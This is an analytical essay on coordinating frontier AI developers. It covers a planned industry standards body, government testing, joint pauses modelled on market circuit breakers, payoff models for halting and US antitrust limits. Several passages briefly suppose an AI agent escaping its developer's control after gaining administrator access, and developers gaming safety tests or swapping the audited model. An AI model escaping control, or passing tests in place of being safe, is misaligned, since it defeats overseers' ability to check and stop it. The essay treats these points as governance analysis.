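AI developers share the nuclear utilities' fear that one company's accident will lead to stricter rules for all of them. But most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies, so an engineer on loan from another plant learned nothing that could help win customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Google's data centres would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would therefore need independent inspectors, whose judgments would carry less weight than those of people who do the same job.

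### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modeled on FINRA to oversee the most advanced models. Companies would pay for it, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if needed.

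OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies have dropped the government half of the idea and plan to set up the body on their own, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). As of 5 December, they had not announced a launch. One news aggregator describes the body as already existing, but this seems to be a misreading of the plan.

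*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) is the fullest public account of the plan and summarises The Information's reporting in Chinese. The White House had drafted an order to create a joint public and private regulator, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed new rules. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

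The Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The founders haven't settled whether it would test models itself, how it would divide the work with the government's testing centre, or who could join. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the plan doesn't yet include enforcement powers.

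FINRA's strength comes from SEC oversight and a law that requires firms to join, and the companies' plan has neither. It looks more like INPO without the backing of an insurer or a regulator. None of the planned functions would settle a clash between two release dates. The 30-day review would help if the founders kept it, because the Authority would then know each member's date early enough to run a ten-day dispute procedure. The Authority's power to certify auditors could also give it some leverage if banks and insurers came to expect certified audits, because it could then require auditors to check whether a company had followed the panel's decisions.

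### The government's testing centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, tests models that developers submit voluntarily. This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told officials to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

The U.S. centre is in poor shape to settle disputes. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its test results, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

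The centre's independence is in doubt too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more attention and money, but a company out of favour with the president would be foolish to let the centre decide its release date, and a foreign developer would be at least as wary.

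The centre would be more useful as a technical witness. Its testers could tell a panel how many software flaws a model is likely to find, so the panel wouldn't have to rely on the developers' estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute has three years of experience in testing advanced models and could do the same. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Politics can interfere there too. The Trump administration blocked American developers from giving the institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only in October.

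### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) describes its four measures. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

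The agreement is only 308 words long, which limits what it can do. Emirates 24/7's *Silicon Valley AI founders back Trump's self-policing AI safety plan* quotes David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, calling it "no substitute for hard law". Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* argues that the four measures add little to what the companies had already promised, but that a further clause, in which the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, could matter more. Executives from six rivals now have an official reason to meet, and the second step of a dispute procedure needs an arrangement like this.

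The accord's signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January. The auditors could eventually check whether each company's filings were honest. But a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty beyond embarrassment, and Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed.

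| Body | Can a company stay out? | Strongest penalty | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Not if it trades securities with the public | Expulsion from the business | The SEC, then the courts |
| INPO | In theory, but no American reactor operator does | A bad grade and dearer insurance | Nobody, though a regulator inspects the same plants |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Probably | Not decided | Not decided |
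| CAISSI | Yes | None | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |
| White House accord | Yes | None | Nobody |

### Who writes the rules

The Standards Authority's critics worry more about who would control it than about its weakness. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The concern is plausible because the Authority would define which models count as "frontier" and so need testing. If a test cost $5 million, Google could easily afford it, but the expense could put a company with $20 million in revenue out of business. Rules can also hurt rivals without naming them. For example, requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would shut out everyone who publishes weights for download.

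The founders would also benefit commercially. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' fears are "very genuinely held", but he thinks the companies are vulnerable to cheaper open models, which by one September estimate were only about four months behind. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption from competition law "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers already complained of being left out after the largest companies met officials at the White House in August.

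The founders' best reply is that few others know how to test these models, which takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. Hassabis argued that industry would therefore have to provide most of the money, and the plan exempts start-ups and academic projects. The working group planning the Authority has also considered outsiders for senior positions, including Beth Barnes, who founded the testing group METR. Another candidate, Paul Christiano, is not independent, because he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation as well as advising the government's centre. Meta and many open-model developers would probably not face the first round of assessments, though they could later if their models became capable enough.

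Defenders of the plan are also only partly right that nobody else is acting. Others are, but none has offered to settle a dispute between two developers. In November six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, promised some independent testing and early warnings in the Paris Call. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that neither the United States nor China signed it and that nobody knows how its signatories will enforce it. In October about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of incidents (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*), but that body doesn't exist. OpenAI has asked for a stronger government centre in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

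Specialist expertise matters much more for writing test methods than for settling disputes. Only a few organisations can tell whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but almost anyone competent can compare two filing dates or decide whether an emergency was real. The founders will also be parties to most of the cases. It would therefore make sense for the Standards Authority to write the tests and for an established arbitration institution to appoint the panel that settles disputes.

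FINRA's board has more public members than industry ones, and small firms elect three of their own. An AI body could also reserve seats for small developers and for those that publish their weights, since the latter would be harmed by a rule that delayed open models but not hosted ones. The founders would still provide most of the funding, so the charter should fix their contributions several years ahead to prevent a company from cutting off the panel's money after losing a case.

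## Joint halts when nobody holds a common off-switch

When a panel decides which of two developers releases first, only the other has to wait. A joint halt is harder to arrange because every developer has to stop at about the same time, and each can stop only its own systems. American stock exchanges have had rules for coordinated trading halts since 1988. AI companies so far have only proposals, some from their own chief executives.

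### What a joint halt needs

Suppose three developers want to be ready for another incident like July's break-in at Hugging Face. Their agreement would need five parts:

1. A trigger. The companies define in advance the event that stops them all, such as an agent gaining administrator access to an outsider's system and staying beyond its developer's control for six hours.
2. A measurement they all trust. An outside tester reads the developer's logs and announces whether the event fits the definition.
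3. The stop itself. Each company shuts down its own agents of the same kind and pauses the training of larger models.
4. Proof. The tester checks that every company has stopped.
5. A restart rule. The halt might end after 14 days unless the tester finds that the cause remains.

The tester never touches a company's machines, but its announcement stops three businesses at once. So the companies would want a definition of the triggering event that leaves little room for judgement. But a more exact definition could more easily exclude a dangerous event that falls just outside it.

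Verifying that everyone has stopped is probably the hardest part of a joint halt. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. The article argues that from outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering questions about recipes. Electricity use is a better clue, but a developer could mix the two kinds of work to hide a training run. A halt on releases is easy to check, and inspectors on site could check a halt on large training runs, but nobody has a good way to check a halt on developing new ideas.

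### How stock exchanges stop together

American stock exchanges use the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, to decide when to halt trading. If it falls 7% below the previous day's close, they all stop trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

Each exchange stops its own computers from matching buyers with sellers. Brokers who trade shares privately must also stop, as must the markets in options and futures, which are contracts whose value depends on share prices. There is no central switch, but everyone acts on the same number within seconds.

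Before 2020 the exchanges had halted together only once, in 1997, under an older version of the rule. Then the 7% trigger stopped trading four times in eight trading days, as the coronavirus spread:

| Date in March 2020 | Trigger reached | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | As the market opened at 9:30 | Down 12.0% |
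| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% trigger. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts and concluded that they had worked as intended and calmed the market without doing harm. That is encouraging, but the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. On three of the four days, the market closed lower than it was when trading stopped.

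A halt may also hasten the fall it is meant to interrupt. If investors expect to be unable to sell after a 7% fall, some will sell at 6%, which pushes the market towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a 2024 model by Hui Chen, Jiang Wang and colleagues, prices swing more sharply and trading surges as the market nears the trigger, and they found some support for the model in market data. China had a case in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January the market hit the first trigger, reopened, and hit the second within minutes. On 7 January trading ended for the day within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after it had been in force for four trading days. Having the two triggers so close together probably made matters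 worse.

AI developers could create a magnet effect of their own. A company that sees a trigger approaching might release its model early so that customers have it before the halt begins, or start a long training run if the agreement lets existing runs finish. The companies could reduce this by including existing runs in the halt and letting only the tester see scores as they approach the threshold. They would also have less time to rush if the trigger were a sudden event, such as a break-in, rather than a gradually rising score.

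The exchanges have other advantages. Their trigger is a public number, an exchange that kept trading would be easy to detect, and the shorter halts end after a set time. Their regulator, the SEC, approved the rules and can punish an exchange that breaks them. The closest equivalent for AI would be a law that made the halt compulsory.

### Coordinated pausing, a plan from 2023

The most detailed plan for AI developers dates from a time when models were much weaker. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that a failed safety test should stop the whole industry's work on similar models:

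1. Testers examine the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also holds back similar models, restricts access to those already in use and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
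4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer, perhaps with outside help.
5. The companies resume once the models meet a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the restart threshold higher than the one that caused the pause, with harder and more varied tests. This is sensible, since a developer could otherwise make a small repair, pass the same test and trigger another halt a week later. But they don't say where either threshold should be or which models count as similar. A company would fight especially over the definition of "similar", because a broad one could stop its whole business because of a competitor's failure.

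They describe four ways to put the plan into effect:

| Version | What makes a developer stop | Who checks | Who allows the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
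| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

They like the voluntary version least. They think the shared auditor is the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept, and they eventually want a legal requirement. Because a developer can break a contract and pay the penalty, they suggest linking penalties to revenue. They also suggest that cloud companies could require pauses in their terms of service and cut off customers that kept training, though some would then be cutting off a competitor.

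Alaga and Schuett list many objections to their own plan. One of the largest is competition law, which they do not claim to resolve. Another is that companies could use the trigger against each other. A leader might declare a danger to halt its competitors' work, and a company that had fallen behind might welcome a pause to catch up. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make such misuse riskier but wouldn't remove the temptation.

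Developers could also train models to pass the tests without making them safe, or deploy a different version from the one the auditor examined. To detect such a switch, Alaga and Schuett suggest that the company hosting the model compare a digital fingerprint of its weights with the auditor's copy. Repeated pauses for minor dangers could make people ignore a serious one. If engineers keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, they could apply all the improvements when it ends, causing a sudden jump in capability. Some safety work also makes models more capable, which makes it harder to separate the work a halt should permit from the work it should stop.

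They thought fears that China would catch up during a pause were overblown, partly because Chinese companies were well behind and had less reason to build the most advanced models, but that judgement now looks mistaken.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

The discussion returned this year because AI had begun to speed up AI research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI wanted an international body that could, among other things, help the world slow development when necessary. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask anybody to slow down yet.

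The statement had 1,224 signatures within a day or so and later 1,324, according to Willison. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a count of 546 signers from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory (2%). Almost nobody from SpaceX's AI business signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which is unusual for such strong competitors.

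In September, five state legislators responsible for AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). This is closer to a joint halt, but the legislators didn't propose a trigger.

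Anthropic's chief executive published a plan nine days later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each developer gives outside testers continuing access like an employee's, so that they can examine its training methods as well as its finished models and report incidents.
2. Coordination among democracies. Developers there agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
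3. Global coordination. The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting", and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. According to The New Indian Express, his essay describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Embedded evaluators would be useful for any joint halt, because they could take measurements and check that a company had stopped.

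### How companies and governments replied

Three competitors replied within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

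Musk then qualified his support, as he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outsiders could verify this restraint most easily, but it wouldn't stop companies from using models internally to build their successors, which worries Amodei most.

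Meta's position is less clear. Its chief scientist signed the July statement, but Mark Zuckerberg was not among the chief executives who endorsed Amodei's plan that day. Zuckerberg later signed the White House accord and called it a starting point for industry standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay. At the accord's signing he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reported. The accord's text doesn't provide for a halt. It also sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company's auditor could find a danger that another's had never looked for.

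China's state-run *Global Times* portrayed the plan as an attempt to hold the country back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation has some basis. Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy, and it is hard to ask a rival to stop alongside you while trying to widen your lead over it.

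November's Paris Call includes a promise on shutdown. But its signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web, so no shared trigger would require one company to stop because of another's model. Google and Meta didn't sign it.

### What has changed since September

Anthropic has done the most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei reported that outside evaluators had begun work and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wider pacing of development. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company had unilaterally moved the start of its next model's training from November to January at the earliest, paused the general release of new frontier models, and promised to wait 14 days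 before using any new frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

Anthropic used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which suggests that a pause can achieve something. But the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it with slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The wait has one advantage as a model for a joint rule, because it starts on the day training ends, which is a simple starting point for every company and one that an embedded evaluator could check.

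The evaluators' access is disappointing so far. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have let them in but, to protect intellectual property, haven't given them the full access of an employee. Anthropic is also paying one evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. With so much money at stake, Accenture would find it awkward to announce that Anthropic had triggered a halt. Paying evaluators from a fund that every developer contributes to would help.

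The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. However, neither government has agreed to stop anything if the other reports a serious incident.

The companies are mostly making these decisions separately. Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slower pace hurts a leader less than it hurts a company trying to catch up, so the rivals' supportive statements are weak evidence that they would stop.

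### When a company would stop

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that no laboratory felt it could afford to brake alone. Whether that makes a joint halt impossible depends on what a company gains by continuing while the other stops. Suppose two companies, A and B, value the outcomes as follows, and neither can see what the other has done until the halt is over:

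| A's choice | If B halts | If B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 2 |

If both halt, each gets 4 because both have time to make their models safer. If A halts alone, it loses its customers and gets nothing. B's figures are the same with the roles reversed.

Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will halt. A's expected payoff is 4p if it halts and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it continues. Halting is better for A when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which is when p is greater than two-thirds. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will halt, it will continue, although both would be better off if both halted.

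Now suppose continuing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the company that keeps going gains a lead its competitor can never close. A's expected value from continuing rises to 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Halting would be better only if p were more than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so A keeps going even if it is certain that B will stop. Only this second case is a prisoner's dilemma. In the first, the companies mainly lack confidence in each other, and a credible public promise could be enough for both to halt.

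Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find both cases in a model of two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. They call the first "Trust" and the second "Preemption". In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. If the states fear catastrophe enough relative to the value of winning, both may prefer to pause. A smaller prize for the winner, or more doubt about whether anyone can win, also makes a pause easier to sustain. Trump's remark about winners therefore describes the conditions in which a halt is least likely. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and governments may not weigh a 15% risk as carefully as the model assumes.

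### What verification changes

If an evaluator can tell A promptly that B is still running, A can restart and lose less. If the evaluator finds out halfway through the halt, and gains and losses build up evenly, A gets nothing for the first half and half of the ordinary race's 2 for the second, or 1 in total. B gets half of 3 plus half of 2, or 2.5, instead of 3. If p is the chance that B will halt, halting is then worth 1 + 3p to A and continuing is worth 2 + 0.5p, so A needs only a 40% chance that B will halt.

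The same calculation for other detection times gives these results:

| When A learns that B hasn't stopped | Chance of B halting that A needs, if continuing alone is worth 3 | If continuing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |
| A tenth of the way through | About 10% | About 11% |
| Halfway | 40% | 67% |
| Two-thirds of the way | 50% | No chance is enough |
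| Only afterwards | 67% | No chance is enough |

When continuing alone is worth 3, verification makes it easier for developers to act on trust they might have anyway. When continuing alone is worth 5, verification makes a halt possible, because prompt detection removes most of the reward for cheating. Detection has to come before two-thirds of the halt has passed, which means by the ninth day of a 14-day halt. An evaluator inside the company could probably detect cheating that quickly, but an annual audit couldn't.

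Detection helps only if it changes what the cheater finally wins. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race over many rounds in which a careless developer caught by outsiders loses that round's income to its careful competitor, but still takes the whole final prize if it finishes first. Self-improving AI could have a similar effect, because a few weeks of secret progress might be worth far more than their share of the halt's length. Companies would then need to detect cheating within days or, in the example, set a penalty above 1, so that the payoff from cheating, 5 minus the penalty, falls below the 4 from stopping together.

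### Companies outside the agreement

A third company, C, that never joined would weaken the halt even if A and B trusted each other completely. Suppose C wins customers from both while they are stopped, so that stopping together is worth 3.5 to each instead of 4. In the first case, without verification, A would then need to be 80% sure that B will stop, instead of 67%. If C takes a point or more from each, even certainty about B gives A no reason to stop, because A can get 3 by continuing.

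Verification between A and B can make up for only part of this. If they could detect cheating immediately, neither could gain by continuing secretly, and a joint halt would be worthwhile as long as C took less than 2 from each. If C takes more, A and B are better off racing, even if each can see everything the other does. In the second case, with detection halfway through, cheating is worth 3.5, so the agreement fails if C takes more than half a point.

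How much C takes depends on how far behind it is and how long the halt lasts. Amodei says American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. If the best open models are about four months behind, as estimated in September, a two-week halt would barely matter to the leaders, while a six-month halt could erase their lead. The gap might close more slowly than that, because some followers train on the leaders' answers and would have less to learn from while the leaders released nothing new.

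Roussel and colleagues also describe a case they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe and the follower races for its one chance to overtake. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's plan fits this case, and that sharing evidence of danger with Beijing would do more to end the race than chip controls would. Evidence would help if it convinced the follower that it too would suffer from losing control of a model. Chip controls could still gain time by reducing the follower's chance of winning, though they also make it less willing to cooperate.

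A, B and C could reach a partial bargain in two ways. A and B could agree to a short halt and renew it only while C stays behind, or they could agree to a halt that begins only when C joins. Companies that fear an outsider may prefer the second, but it gives C a veto. The first lets A and B start without C, and an evaluator can tell them at each renewal how much of their lead remains.

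## What competition law allows

A joint halt requires competitors to agree to do less for a while, and release windows require them to agree on when to sell. American law has punished agreements of this kind since 1890, including some whose participants believed they were protecting the public.

### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal for separate parties to agree to restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints.

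A plaintiff first has to show that the companies agreed. A developer that slows down for its own reasons doesn't break Section 1, even if its rivals slow down a week later. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a case against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territory, because each might have chosen to do so alone.

The court then decides how strictly to judge the agreement. Agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output are normally illegal "per se", meaning the court condemns them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as better products. Defendants win most rule-of-reason cases, so the choice of test matters a great deal.

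Limits on output belong in the strict group because they raise prices just as price agreements do. Suppose two companies together sell 100 units a month at $10 each. They agree to sell only 80, and the shortage raises the price to $14. Their income rises from $1,000 to $1,120, while their customers pay more for fewer units. AI subscriptions usually have a fixed monthly price, so the harm there would be a weaker model for the same money.

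Safety has been a poor defence for agreements that limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) concludes that a joint pause might fail even under the rule of reason, because judges are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry. But Felstead adds that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't customers.

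Agreements between rivals can sometimes escape automatic condemnation if the rivals are producing something together. College football teams must agree on rules to have a game to sell, so in 1984 the Supreme Court used the rule of reason to judge their association's limit on televised games, though it still struck the limit down. Lawyers call a restriction "ancillary" when it is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. According to the French technology site Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks this doctrine protects agreements that prevent catastrophic risks. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge is less hopeful. He thinks the AI companies have trapped themselves by asking for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that slowed releases as a side effect.

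### When a coordinator carries the agreement

Competitors can make an illegal agreement through a go-between without ever meeting. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The go-between is the hub, its dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and the agreement among the competitors is the rim. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

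In the 1930s a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight, which asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it, but the Supreme Court inferred an agreement in 1939 because each knew that the others had received the request and that complying alone would lose it business. More recently, courts found that Apple had organised a rise in e-book prices by assuring each of five publishers that the others were joining. Apple paid $450 million to settle the claims.

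An AI coordinator is by design a hub between rival developers. If it tells developer A that its release overlaps with another risky one, A learns a fact and decides alone what to do. If it tells A that B will wait until April provided that A holds back a smaller model, it is passing on an offer. Once A accepts, the rivals have an agreement, and the coordinator could be liable too, as Apple was in the e-books case. A warning that includes the other company's name and phone number is the most useful for avoiding a clash, but it is also riskier because it leads rivals to discuss launch dates.

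The shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett favoured for joint halts has the same weakness, even though each developer would sign a contract only with the auditor. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that this arrangement could work like a coordinated limit on output, since one company's failed test would hold back another's products. If the auditor were independent and used objective tests, the companies could at least argue that the rule of reason should apply.

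### Four designs, from safest to riskiest

| Design | Legal risk | Likely test | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Low | Rule of reason | Alerts that reveal future plans |
| Shared test standards | Low to moderate | Rule of reason | Standards that shut out a competitor |
| Assigned release windows | High | Uncertain | Rivals agreeing when to sell |
| Agreed caps on training compute | Very high | Probably per se | Rivals agreeing how much to develop |

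An incident alert gives rivals information about something that has already happened, such as a jailbreak or an agent's escape, and each company decides alone how to respond. Two Supreme Court timber cases show why it matters that the information is about the past. In 1921 the Court ruled against hardwood producers who reported their individual sales and estimated their future production, while their association's analyst urged them not to overproduce. In 1925 it allowed makers of maple flooring to pool figures on average costs and past sales.

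In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or help one another to prevent, investigate or mitigate a cyber threat. The exemption does not cover warnings that a model is good at designing biological viruses, because that is not a cyber threat. The act is temporary, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it for a short period.

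Shared test standards usually help customers, but companies can use them to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited new members to a private fire-safety association to vote down plastic pipe at its annual meeting. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that competition law applied to their conduct, even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code. An AI standard that only hosted models could meet would draw the same complaint from developers that publish their weights. AI Central observes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it.

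Agreeing on how to test models is therefore legally safer than agreeing on what happens to a model that fails. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that promise to slow down together from companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables.

Agreeing on release windows is riskier because developers compete on launch dates. The FTC ruled in 1989 that car dealers in Detroit had broken the law by agreeing to close on Saturdays and most weekday evenings, and an appeals court largely upheld the ruling in 1992. The dealers had agreed only on when customers could shop, not on prices or on how many cars to sell.

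Airport slots are a limited precedent for AI developers because the FAA assigns them. A 2003 law lets the Transportation Department ask airlines to discuss cutting flights at a badly congested airport, but an FAA official must chair the meeting, every scheduled airline may attend, and the talks must be limited to that airport and its congested hours. No equivalent law covers AI developers.

Paying a rival to change its deployment date would increase the legal risk. In FTC v. Actavis (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug company's payment to keep a cheaper competitor off the market could be illegal even though the company had a patent. A developer that pays a rival to wait a week would have no patent to justify the payment. Offering a testing slot instead of cash would still be payment for delay.

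Some of the benefits of release windows do not require an agreement between developers. A laboratory can decide on its own how many models to test in March, and a maintainer can decide how many bug reports to open each fortnight. Refusing a testing slot to a developer that broke its release window would be harder to defend, because the laboratory would then be enforcing a limit that rivals had agreed on.

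Caps on training compute come closest to what the Sherman Act prohibits. Arguing that compute is an ingredient rather than a product may not help developers, since macaroni makers lost a similar case. After a poor harvest in 1961 made durum wheat scarce, their association promoted a blend that was only half durum. In 1965 an appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this was illegal per se because it held down the price of durum.

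A cap also needs commitments, notices, checks and penalties to work. As Felstead points out, these features would be the best evidence of an illegal agreement and its terms.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) and Google in federal court in the Northern District of California, accusing them of breaking antitrust law by colluding to slow AI development. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. According to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), they want to represent every individual in the United States who has paid for one of the four services since 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay on pacing.

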